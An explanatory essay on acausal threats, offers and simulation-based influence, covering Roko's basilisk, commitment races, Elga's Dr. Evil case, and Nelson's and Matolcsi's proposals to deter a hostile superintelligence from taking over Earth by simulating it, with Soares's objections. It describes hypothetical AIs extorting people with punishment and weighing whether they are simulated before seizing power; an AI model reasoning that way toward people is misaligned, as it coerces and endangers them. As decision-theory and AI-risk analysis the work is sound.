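"I will not help you unless you comply" can be a threat or an offer. Suppose help is worth 10 to the target and complying makes her worse off by 5, so she gains 5 overall if she complies and is helped. If the baseline is what the speaker would have done had he not been trying to influence anyone, the statement is a threat if he would have helped her anyway, because she would have gained 10. It is an offer if he would not have helped her, because she would have gained nothing.

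| | He would have helped anyway | He would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Target's baseline | 10 | 0 |
| If she complies | 5 | 5 |
| If she refuses | 0 | 0 |
| His proposal is | a threat | an offer |

The speaker's words are the same in both columns, and so are the results of complying and refusing. To tell the two cases apart, the target would have to know what the speaker would otherwise have done, which is difficult with a neighbour and even more difficult with someone in another world.

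Philosophers also disagree about which baseline to use. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner shouldn't be beating him at all. Kiener's *Coercion* reports that Nozick let the victim's preference decide between the two baselines, which makes the proposal a threat. Comparing a proposal with what usually happens can also make an offer look like a threat. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes a merchant who raises his prices, an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's criticism of Nozick. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a less attractive offer.

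Withheld rescue raises the same problem. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* considers someone who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you give him $1,000. This seems like extortion because he should save the child anyway, which makes rescue the default. But if he would otherwise have walked past, his proposal counts as an offer under the baseline used in the table, though a despicable one.

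That baseline helps to show how the speaker would react to a target known for refusing, and is not meant as a moral standard. An owner who beats his slave out of habit would continue even if he knew the slave would never bargain, whereas a man who takes up beating people to make them work would have no reason to start if he knew they would refuse. The philosopher David Zimmerman's example of an island employer resembles the second case. The employer offers a pittance for the work of a woman who is destitute only because he stops anyone from building a boat. If he stops them to get cheap labour, that is already part of his attempt to influence her, so the baseline is the life she would have if she could leave.

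Sometimes the speaker's intentions don't settle whether something is a threat or an offer. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong describes a photographer who sells pictures of adulterous couples back to them. He may have caught them by accident, or he may wait where such couples meet because he plans to make money from them. He may also spend time there without any such plan, while photographers who work elsewhere leave the trade because they can't make a living. Nobody in this last case set out to extort anything, but the practice would still die out if couples stopped paying.

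### How an acausal threat could work

The argument that acausal threats can work has four premises:

1. The threatener can predict whether the target would comply.
2. The target can foresee the threat, including what he demands and what he will do if she refuses.
3. The threatener is committed to punishing refusal, even though punishing costs him something.
4. The target complies because of this.

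If all four are true, the threatener gets what he wants from someone he will never observe. The payoffs might look like this, with the outcome of no threat set at zero:

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target complies | 5 | −5 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener punishes | −1 | −10 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

These numbers meet Armstrong's conditions for extortion. The threatener likes compliance best but would rather back down than punish, and the target would rather have had no threat than either comply or be punished. If refusing left her where she would have been without the threat, he would only be threatening to walk away from a deal, as people often do in ordinary negotiations.

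A robber can see whether his victim hands over the money, but a threatener in another world has to work out what the target would do. The target's task may be harder, because she needs to know roughly who is threatening her and what he wants. She can't respond to a threat she has never thought of, and a vague suspicion that someone might punish some action doesn't tell her what to do.

She also needs a reason to believe that he would punish her. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) observes that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out harms the threatener or is irrational. A threatener can make his threat believable by binding himself irrevocably, staking something he would lose by backing down, making the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing irrational, perhaps by actually being so. Most of these techniques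 work best when the victim is watching. A distant threatener can still bind himself or be irrational, but the victim can discover this only by inferring how he makes decisions.

A causal decision theorist would be bad at making acausal threats. Once the target had refused, punishing her would lower his payoff by 1 and change nothing, so he would back down, and a target who understood this could ignore him. An updateless agent, however, might adopt a policy of punishing refusal because of how the policy affects targets who foresee it. He would then carry out the punishment even if the policy had influenced no one.

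### When threatening pays

Let *p* be the probability that the target complies, *G* what the threatener gains if she does, and *K* what it costs him to punish her. Threatening is better for him than doing nothing if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently *p* > *K*/(*G* + *K*).

If a threatener gains 5 when the target complies and loses 1 when the target refuses, the threat is worth making only if the chance of compliance is greater than one in six. At exactly one in six, his expected gain and expected loss are both 5/6.

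This assumes that the target exists and would not have done what he wants anyway. If there was already a 10% chance that she would, only the increase counts as a gain from the threat, so he needs (*p* − 0.1) × 5 > 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must exceed one in four. If instead she would not have done it anyway, but there is only one chance in ten that she exists and he has to punish based only on his prediction, he gets the gain a tenth as often but has to punish just as often. He then needs *p* to exceed two in three. Threatening people who may not exist is therefore less worthwhile than threatening people who certainly do.

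Retaliation raises the threshold too. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy all his money, which would cost her $500. She expects to gain from the threat only if the probability that Bob complies is above about 33%. If Bob is certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money, punishing him costs her $2,500, and the required probability rises to about 71%. A target in another world can't touch the threatener's possessions, but can retaliate if the threatener cares about what happens in the target's world.

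The inequality also explains why refusal affects threats and offers differently. *Credible commitments* notes that carrying out a threat leaves its maker worse off when the threat fails, whereas keeping a promise does so when the promise succeeds. Suppose the other agent instead promised a reward that lowered his own payoff by 2. He would net 3 if the target accepted and lose nothing if she didn't, so the promise would be worth making however unlikely she was to accept.

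If the target will predictably refuse, *p* is zero. Threatening her then has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 for leaving her alone, so a threatener who understands her has no motive to threaten. She can therefore expect to lose nothing, whereas a target known to comply can expect to lose 5. But once a credible threat has arrived, a target loses 10 by refusing and only 5 by complying, so a causal decision theorist complies. An updateless agent may refuse, because the policy of refusing would have prevented most such threats. By the same reasoning, she should accept worthwhile offers, because people known to turn down offers receive fewer of them.

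An updateless threatener may also have a reason to hold back. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that he might choose as if he didn't yet know whether he would make threats or receive them. With an even chance of each role, a general policy of threatening is worth (5 − 5)/2 = 0 if targets comply and (−1 − 10)/2 = −5.5 if they refuse. Any chance of refusal makes it worse than never threatening. But this gives him a reason to refrain only if his choice is linked closely enough to the choices of agents who might threaten him.

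### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat comes from a July 2010 post by a user called Roko on LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's reference article *Roko's basilisk* recounts the argument and the dispute that followed. The basilisk of legend killed people with a glance, and here the word means information that harms those who learn it.

Roko was writing about Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want after further moral progress. He reasoned that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them, so that people who foresaw the punishment would give more. It would particularly target those who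 had thought about the argument, because they could better model what it would do.

In LessWrong's reconstruction, Alice lives before Bob. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code and is certain that he will one day exist, so his threat seems to affect her before he exists.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way, though popular retellings often present his argument as an appeal to help build the AI.

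Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. The ban attracted far more attention than the post had. Other websites inferred that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By LessWrong's own account, commenters had broadly rejected the argument from the start, and those who reported otherwise cited no evidence except the site's moderation. Roko, however, reported that one person had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea.

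Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant of the idea might be dangerous and saw no benefit in reading about it. His original comment only partly supports this account. In it, he called ignoring acausal blackmail the obvious solution, but he also warned that thinking about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail could give them a motive to carry out their threats.

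The most common rebuttal is that an AI that already exists would gain nothing by punishing people for what they did in the past. This is decisive if the AI is a causal decision theorist, but not if it follows a policy chosen for its influence on people who foresee it. Yudkowsky also objected that such an AI would do best if people believed in the punishment but the AI never used resources to carry it out. A person would need to know a great deal about how the AI reasons to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried. He also denied that an AI with humane values would torture anyone, and thought a well-designed agent in Alice's position would refuse.

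The most damaging objection is that a person who can't tell a threatener who would punish her from one who is bluffing, or from one who would punish the opposite behaviour, has no reason to obey any of them. But this objection doesn't apply to agents who can model each other accurately. They have to rely on refusing to give in, and it is uncertain how well that works. LessWrong recommends a credible commitment never to give in to blackmail, but acknowledges that nobody has worked out a formal theory of how to avoid blackmail.

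### Threateners who commit first

A target who always refuses gives the threatener a reason not to threaten, but the target also has a reason to comply if the threatener always punishes refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both sides can read each other's source code, because either side could get its way by making a commitment the other had to take as given.

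In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Such agents therefore want to commit themselves as early as possible.

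An agent commits early if it does so before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of when either of them lives. A target who thinks hard enough about distant threateners to work out what one of them has decided has put herself in the weaker position, even if that threatener won't be born for a million years. A policy of refusing threats is itself a commitment, and it works best if the target adopts it before she knows of any particular threat.

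The danger is that agents will commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo argues that sensible agents may foresee this and still not wait, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, although they would all benefit if everyone thought longer. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

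One proposed solution is for an agent to avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised version makes the narrower claim that a small overlap between the two sides' commitments needn't escalate into disaster.

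A target who is worse at predicting than her threatener may have an advantage. If he can predict her perfectly but she can't predict him, he can verify that she will refuse, while his own commitments can't influence her because she doesn't know about them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports this argument but leaves the question open. The advantage also depends on whether she really would refuse.

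### Imperfect prediction and threateners who don't respond to it

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, points out that human beings can't commit to anything with complete certainty. If there are vast numbers of copies of a person, some will presumably give in, and the post suggests that a threatener could benefit from them. But he benefits overall only if enough of them give in. Suppose he gains 5 when a target gives in and loses 1 when he punishes a target who refuses. If one target in a thousand gives in, he gains an average of 0.005 per target and loses 0.999 by punishing the rest. The objection is stronger if punishment uses very few of his resources. If his gain is a million times his loss, he comes out ahead once more than about one target in a million gives in.

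Prediction errors can also expose refusers to threats. Suppose 20 people in every 100 would comply and 80 would refuse, and the threatener classifies each person correctly 80% of the time. He expects 32 people to comply, but only 16 of them would. That is still well above the one-in-six threshold for making a threat, so he threatens all 32. Of the 68 he expects to refuse, only 4 would comply, so he leaves them alone. A refuser therefore has a 20% chance of being punished and losing 10, an average loss of 2, while a complier has an 80% chance of facing a demand and losing 5, an average loss of 4.

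Refusing is still the better policy, but if the punishment were a loss of 30 instead of 10, refusers would lose an average of 6 and compliers would do better. In general, if the threatener predicts correctly with probability *a*, refusing is better when the ratio of the loss from punishment to the loss from complying is below *a*/(1 − *a*). That limit is 4 at 80% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy.

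These figures hold the number of compliers fixed, but the threatener's behaviour depends on that number. If fewer than about 5% of people would comply, he does better by threatening nobody, even those he expects to give in. If more than about 44% would comply, he threatens everybody. Refusers therefore protect one another from threats. An agent has another reason to refuse if her choice is evidence about what many similar agents would choose, because giving in would suggest that a larger share of them are worth threatening.

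Some threateners may punish refusal whether or not they expect the threat to work. Suppose a fraction *s* of the threateners an agent might face do this, while the rest predict her perfectly and threaten her only if she would comply. With the original payoffs, she loses an average of 10*s* if she refuses and 5 if she complies, so refusing is better if *s* is below 0.5. If she lost 100 when punished, refusing would be better only if *s* were below 0.05.

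The case for refusing depends on why these threateners are so stubborn. If they became stubborn because they expected targets to give in, then giving in is what makes stubbornness attractive, and the case for refusing still applies. Yudkowsky holds that an agent can't escape a refusal policy merely by committing earlier. If the threateners are stubborn out of malice or by mistake, refusing won't deter them, but complying is also pointless if they will inflict the harm whatever the target does.

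### Legitimate demands mistaken for threats

An agent who refuses every demand backed by a threat of harm will refuse some that she ought to meet. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Armstrong notes that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default, although they demanded fair treatment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept threats of retaliation because the practice benefits the average person, whereas extortion harms most people. It applies the same test to laws that punish bystanders for failing to help in an emergency. Such laws are technically extortion if a pure egoist would have walked past, but they leave most people better off.

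Two agents may also apply different tests in good faith. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about which demands count as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other to any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and the first agent values every unit while the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution, which has the largest product of gains, gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives about 6.7 of a possible 10 and the second about 3.3 of a possible 5. If the first agent insists on 6.7 and the second on 5, their claims add up to more than 10, and they end up at war even though each meant only to resist bullying.

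Yudkowsky's answer is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. In the Ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the other person demands $6 of $10 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than the $5 they would get by demanding a fair share.

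In the example with 10 units, the second agent would accept a demand for 6.7 almost 75% of the time, so the two would fight about one time in four instead of always. The rule makes excessive demands unprofitable without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair, but they lose more on average as their views of fairness diverge. If the first agent sincerely believed it deserved 9 units, the second would refuse about 44% of the time, and whenever it refused, both would lose everything they could have shared.

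## Using simulated copies to influence an agent

An agent who can make convincing copies of someone can influence her without reaching her. If the copies have all her evidence, she can't be sure that she isn't one of them, so anything the simulator does to the copies may be happening to her.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The best-known case comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, telling him that it has built a replica of his battlestation and put a duplicate of him, "Dup", inside. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is reading the same message. If Dup deactivates the battlestation and surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise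 it will torture him.

The Force can't harm Dr. Evil himself, but Elga argues that he should now think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup. Suppose he assigns a value of 100 to launching the bomb, −1,000 to being tortured, and 0 to surrendering. Refusing then has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 1,000 = −450, so he should surrender, even if he is a causal decision theorist.

This relies on the principle that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. The principle doesn't require anyone to take seriously the idea that she is a brain in a vat in some other possible world, with almost entirely false beliefs. Elga contrasts that case with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell about a maintenance man who, while dusting brains in vats, notices that they are all running a program labelled "maintenance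 man dusts brains in vats". The man has good reason to worry, because he already believes that those brains exist in his own world.

### Should the credences be equal?

Elga's argument for equal credences starts with a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads:

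1. It should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The third implies that "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, and the two heads possibilities are at 5% each, so Al is as likely to be the duplicate as to be himself.

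To defend the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and keep the other in a coma. He thinks waking up is no evidence about how the coin landed, because somebody in exactly this state of mind was going to wake either way. If the person who wakes instead trusted his memory of being Al and concluded that the coin landed heads, then Al could predict the night before that whoever woke up would announce with relief that he had made it, although nine times out of ten that person would be the duplicate.

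Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that this reasoning is circular, because its claim about the coma case is justified only if one already accepts the indifference principle. Suppose someone thinks that remembering Al's childhood makes him 90% likely to be Al when both people wake. In the coma case, he gives heads a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and tails a weight of 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so waking up raises his credence in heads to 50%.

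In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the odds, but someone who can't tell which of two people he is may have no odds to go by. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases, such as one with infinitely many duplicates, where no equal credences would add up to one. He also sees problems with Elga's concept of evidence.

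The threat can work even if Dr. Evil thinks he is more likely to be the original than Dup. With the payoffs above, he should surrender as long as his credence in being Dup is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. With 200 of them, his credence in being Dup would be only 1 in 202, and he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

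### When the copies may not exist

Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists because the Force told him. A simulator in another world can't send its target a message, so the target has to guess whether anyone is running copies of her. Elga's principle doesn't settle how she should divide her credence between a world with copies and a world without them. The answer depends on whether she uses SSA or SIA, the two rules for reasoning about which observer one is.

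Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone runs nine copies of an agent and rewards each copy that performs a certain act. The original loses 100 by performing the act, and a copy loses nothing. Under SSA, the agent's credence in being a copy is 0.1 × 9/10 = 9%. The act is worthwhile if 0.09 times the reward exceeds 0.91 × 100, which requires a reward above about 1,011. Under SIA, the possibility with copies gets ten times the weight because it contains ten agents in the same position, the original and nine copies. The agent's credence in being a copy is then 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, and the reward only has to exceed about 111.

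An agent with an updateless policy doesn't need to ask which person she is. If she adds up the outcomes for everyone who follows the policy, she expects 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 rewards and a sure loss of 100. The policy is worthwhile if each reward exceeds 100/0.9, or about 111, as under SIA. If she cares about the average outcome for the people who follow it in each possible world, the threshold is 1,011, as under SSA. An apparent disagreement about probability can therefore reappear as a disagreement about how to combine value across people.

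An evidential decision theorist counts the copies twice if she uses SIA and also credits her choice with the rewards of all nine because they choose as she does. She will then perform the act for any reward above about 21. With a reward of 50, her policy gains 45 in expectation and loses 100.

The number of copies also matters differently under the two rules:

| Copies run | Reward needed per copy, SSA | Total, SSA | Reward needed per copy, SIA | Total, SIA |
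|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 1,011 | 9,100 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 910 | 90,100 | 10.1 | 1,000 |

Under SIA, a simulator can offer each copy a smaller reward if it runs more copies, but the total reward it must give stays the same. Under SSA, the required total rises with each copy, and the required reward per copy never falls below 900, because the agent's credence in being a copy can't exceed the 10% chance that copies exist.

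### Agents who care only about base worlds

Dr. Evil wants to avoid torture whether or not he is the original. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that Elga's threat has no effect on an agent who cares only about what happens in the real world, even if it is in a simulation. They think the designer of an AI system might naturally give it this kind of goal. Such an agent reasons that refusing loses nothing it cares about if it is a copy, whereas surrendering harms its goals if it is the original.

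To influence this agent, the simulator has to change something the agent values in the simulator's own world, assuming that is a base world. The scheme is then an acausal trade, and the simulator uses the simulation to check whether the agent would keep to the deal. If the agent values base worlds equally and follows an updateless policy, the number of copies no longer matters. For example, if the simulator has a 10% chance of existing, it must offer the agent more than 1,000 units of value in total for an action that loses the agent 100 units.

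Some goals fall between the two cases. An agent that wants a particular calculation finished may not mind whether this happens in a simulation, because a computer that simulates the calculation also performs it. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, would probably not count simulated paperclips.

### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people could use such copies to deter a hostile AI that doesn't exist yet. He imagined that in 2040 there would be either a friendly AI or a rogue one. The rogue AI's only goal would be to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it would be about to turn the Earth into a computer to do it, killing everybody.

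Nelson would publicly promise that if the friendly AI came first, he would later ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. He would run the copy until it believed it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it chose to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation, but if it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the internet would know about the promise and couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

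In a post called "The Open Promise", Nelson also suggested a vaguer promise, because a friendly AI would be better than he was at designing the first promise. He proposed asking the AI, after the event, which promise would have worked best, and then acting as if people had made it. He would accept only promises that used no more than about one part in 100,000 of humanity's future resources and brought at least a matching benefit, such as reducing the risk of extinction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

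Nelson thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working, and he kept lists of ways it could fail. A rogue AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world was real. It might have a policy of ignoring anything it saw as coercion. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he added that people might break the promise once they were safe. He observed that people never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and that other powerful minds might not either. He doubted that Elga would surrender in Dr. Evil's place, though he admitted that nobody could test this.

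One critic objected that the rogue AI, before looking at the outside world, could make itself unable to understand such promises. Anyone who simulated it would then find that it had committed itself first. The outcome of this commitment race depends on whether the simulator would switch off a copy that had modified itself in this way. Suppose he would, and that the AI is 99% likely to finish its calculation if it takes over the Earth and 90% likely if it spares humanity. Self-modification then improves the AI's chances only if 0.99 times the probability it assigns to being the original exceeds 0.9, so it must be more than about 91% sure that it isn't a copy.

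### Matolcsi's offer of planets

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tried to extend the idea from Nelson's easily satisfied AI to one that wants as much as it can get. He supposes that humanity builds an "aligned" superintelligence, one that does what people want, and comes to control a large part of the universe. Humanity then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI and watches what happens when an unaligned AI takes over.

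The simulators want the AI to prevent any other dangerous AI, leave the humans unharmed, and permanently commit to letting them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The AI has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators give it ten planets in their own world. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it, at most, a computer to live on.

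By complying, an AI that values every planet equally gives up one planet if it is in the base world and gains ten if it is in a simulation, so it should comply if its credence in being simulated is above 1/11. Matolcsi would offer different terms to an AI that cares only about its own survival. This AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to an aligned successor, but would have a 50% chance if it only spared the humans and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

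Matolcsi acknowledges that the title is a joke, since the plan involves no trick. People in worlds where things went well give up resources to save people in worlds where things went badly. He says a total utilitarian should consider this a bad deal because it uses up several planets to save one. He supports the plan anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

### Soares's objections

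Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had argued that decision theory won't save humanity from a hostile AI. They agree that people can't fool a superintelligence with today's computers, get half the universe in exchange for less than half a universe, or compensate the AI with resources it has given them. Matolcsi asks for only one planet and offers resources from worlds where humanity has already won.

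Soares doubts that those worlds could offer enough. If *s* is the share of worlds, weighted by measure, in which humanity succeeds, and *P* is the number of planets each of them hands over in total, an updateless AI that counts planets in all worlds should comply if *sP* > 1 − *s*. If *s* is 20%, *P* must exceed 4, and if *s* is 1%, *P* must exceed 99. But a person who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure about a result that is the same in nearly every quantum branch, so *s* need not be 20%. If success required 75 separate quantum events to go our way, each with even odds, *s* would be about one in 4 × 10²², and Soares thinks the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for humanity in the other worlds.

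Matolcsi replies that the branches could have diverged 200 years ago rather than now, and that any civilization similar enough to ours to come up with the same plan could take part. The survivors could also run more simulations, or offer more in return, if they concluded that success had been unlikely.

Soares also objects that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and humans who never met either can't tell which of them destroyed their neighbours. Matolcsi answers that the survivors can simulate AIs in roughly the proportions in which they arise, and give each what it wants. An AI of a kind that makes up 1% of takeovers then receives 1% of what the survivors give, so its gains and losses shrink by the same factor.

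In a later exchange, Soares argued that the survivors can't get these proportions right. They can produce plausible AIs, but only a tiny fraction of plausible AIs ever exist in a base world. If the survivors' guesses are spread too widely by 20 bits, the chance that they simulate any particular real AI falls by a factor of about a million. Matolcsi answered that the AI can't tell real histories from merely plausible ones either. If humanity succeeds in half of all branches and runs two simulated takeovers in each of those, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. Observing the strength of gravity or that its makers have two eyes doesn't change this probability, since those details are equally surprising whether or not the AI is simulated.

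Soares argued that an AI that sees an orderly world should conclude that it is in the base world because that is the simpler explanation. He conceded that this step felt like an inelegant hack, and that nobody knows how minds much smaller than the universe should weigh such hypotheses. Matolcsi disagreed, and each man was willing to bet $100 that independent judges would side with him. Matolcsi's argument is stronger if the AI is as ignorant as the simulators about which histories occur, but it fails if the AI can work this out more accurately than they can.

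Soares also objected that an AI that cares about the experience of a typical copy should treat the plan as a threat. Such an AI would do better if nobody simulated it, and nobody would bother to if it were known to refuse. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by giving even uncooperative copies a comfortable existence. That makes the plan an offer to an AI that values the total its copies receive. An AI that values the average still loses, because a copy living on one computer lowers the average for an AI that could otherwise have had the universe.

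### Would anyone keep the promise?

The survivors will no longer be in danger when the time comes to pay. One commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a promise if it cost him only one part in a hundred million of his wealth. The commenter replied that this would seem like much more to future utilitarians, for whom each additional planet is worth as much as the last. But Matolcsi doesn't need everyone to agree, because a few people with large fortunes could pay for the whole scheme. He finally asked whether he could reasonably commit on the condition that the plan still had no serious additional drawbacks.

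An AI that spares the Earth may also lose more than one planet, because it might have to build its first factories elsewhere and start expanding later. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most about one part in a hundred million of the resources within reach, which the survivors could still repay.

Another commenter thought the AI could counter the humans' offer with simulations of its own. Suppose humans have a 1% chance of winning and would then run a million simulations. An AI that won the other 99% of the time could run about 91,000 simulations of its own youth, and only one simulated AI in ten would then be in a simulation run by humans. This plan resembles Dr. Evil's use of brains in vats, but those brains faced torture if they surrendered. If nothing depends on what the AI's copies do, adding them doesn't change the comparison between losing one planet in the base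 world and gaining ten from the humans. To counter the offer, the AI would have to reward its copies for refusing.

The simulators' moral limits can also help an AI tell that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or played by willing actors, and he wants every conscious being in the simulation to end up glad that it exists. But if the simulators refused to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it was in the base world. An AI that was constantly miserable might conclude the same, because kind simulators would never have created it. Matolcsi accepts this weakness in the plan because he thinks creating such an AI would be worse.

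### Simulations that both sides watch

Suspecting that they are simulated can also help two agents cooperate, even if both care only about the real world. Kovařík and colleagues consider two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma with a device that first shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. A single simulation doesn't help. Agents who have watched one know that they are real and that nobody will see their choice in time to respond, so they defect.

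The simulated agents can therefore use the device too, as can the agents in their simulation, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not producing a simulation each time it is used. The pair at the deepest level have no simulation to watch, so they act first. The pair above them see what they did and act next, and so on up to the real pair, who act last. Only the real pair's actions affect the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether she is real.

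Suppose each agent cooperates unless she has seen a defection at a lower level. In the ten-unit example, where each agent has 10 units that are worth three times as much to the other, both get 30 if they cooperate. An agent who defects gets 40 if she is real. If she is simulated, everyone above her sees the defection and defects too, so she gets 10. Let *p* be the probability that the device runs each further simulation. However many levels she has watched below her, her chance of being real is 1 − *p*, so defecting is worth 40(1 − *p*) + 10*p*. Cooperating is at least as good if *p* is at least 1/3, and at *p* = 0.99 it is worth 30 while defecting is worth 10.3.

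Kovařík and colleagues prove that any game played with this device is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with each round counting *p* times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. SIA and the version of SSA with the narrowest reference class give the same answer here, because each agent knows how many levels are below her and only one pair in the stack has that number below it. The result also doesn't depend on how one solves Newcomb's problem, since a simulated agent's choice causally affects what the agents above her see.

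The device also has the bad equilibria of repeated games, including mutual defection. In another, one agent forces the other to cooperate while he defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. The authors expect agents to agree to use the device only if they both expect to gain. Cooperation also fails if the number of levels has a known limit. An agent who has watched the maximum number of simulations knows that she is real and defects, so the agents one level down have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at every level below.

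The agents must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange if two donors each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. It would be much harder if the programs had to pay from real bank accounts, because the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Agents in separate worlds also share no device, so each would have to run the whole stack of simulations alone and trust that the other was running the same one.

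## Simulators that choose worlds by their value

The Philosophy Defense Force copies Dr. Evil because it wants something from him. A simulator might also copy whole worlds simply because it thinks they are good. Such selective simulation can take four forms:

- A simulator can start only certain worlds. To start only kind ones, it has to predict how each would turn out, or copy histories that have already run their course.
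- It can run more copies of the worlds it prefers.
- It can stop some worlds sooner than others. This takes no foresight, but by the time it stops a cruel world, people have already suffered there.
- It can treat the inhabitants differently afterwards, for example by moving some of them to a pleasant simulation when they die.

Starting or copying worlds changes how many people live in kind ones. Stopping a world in its year 2100 doesn't change how many people lived there in 2050, so it affects only what those people should expect next. An afterlife leaves no trace the living could find.

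### What selection tells the inhabitants

Suppose there are 100 base worlds with equal populations, 10 of them kind and 90 cruel. Simulators run ten copies of every kind world and never copy a cruel one. There are then 110 kind worlds and 90 cruel ones, so 55% of all people live in kind worlds, even though only 10% of base worlds are kind.

Someone who knew only these numbers and counted all observers equally would be 55% confident that her world was kind. If she then sees that it is kind, she is probably in a simulation, because 100 of the 110 kind worlds are copies. If she sees that it is cruel, she can infer that these simulators did not make it.

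Simulators that choose worlds by their value complicate the simulation argument. Bostrom's indifference principle applies only to people who have no information about which minds are simulated, and with such simulators, the kindness or cruelty of one's own world is information of that kind.

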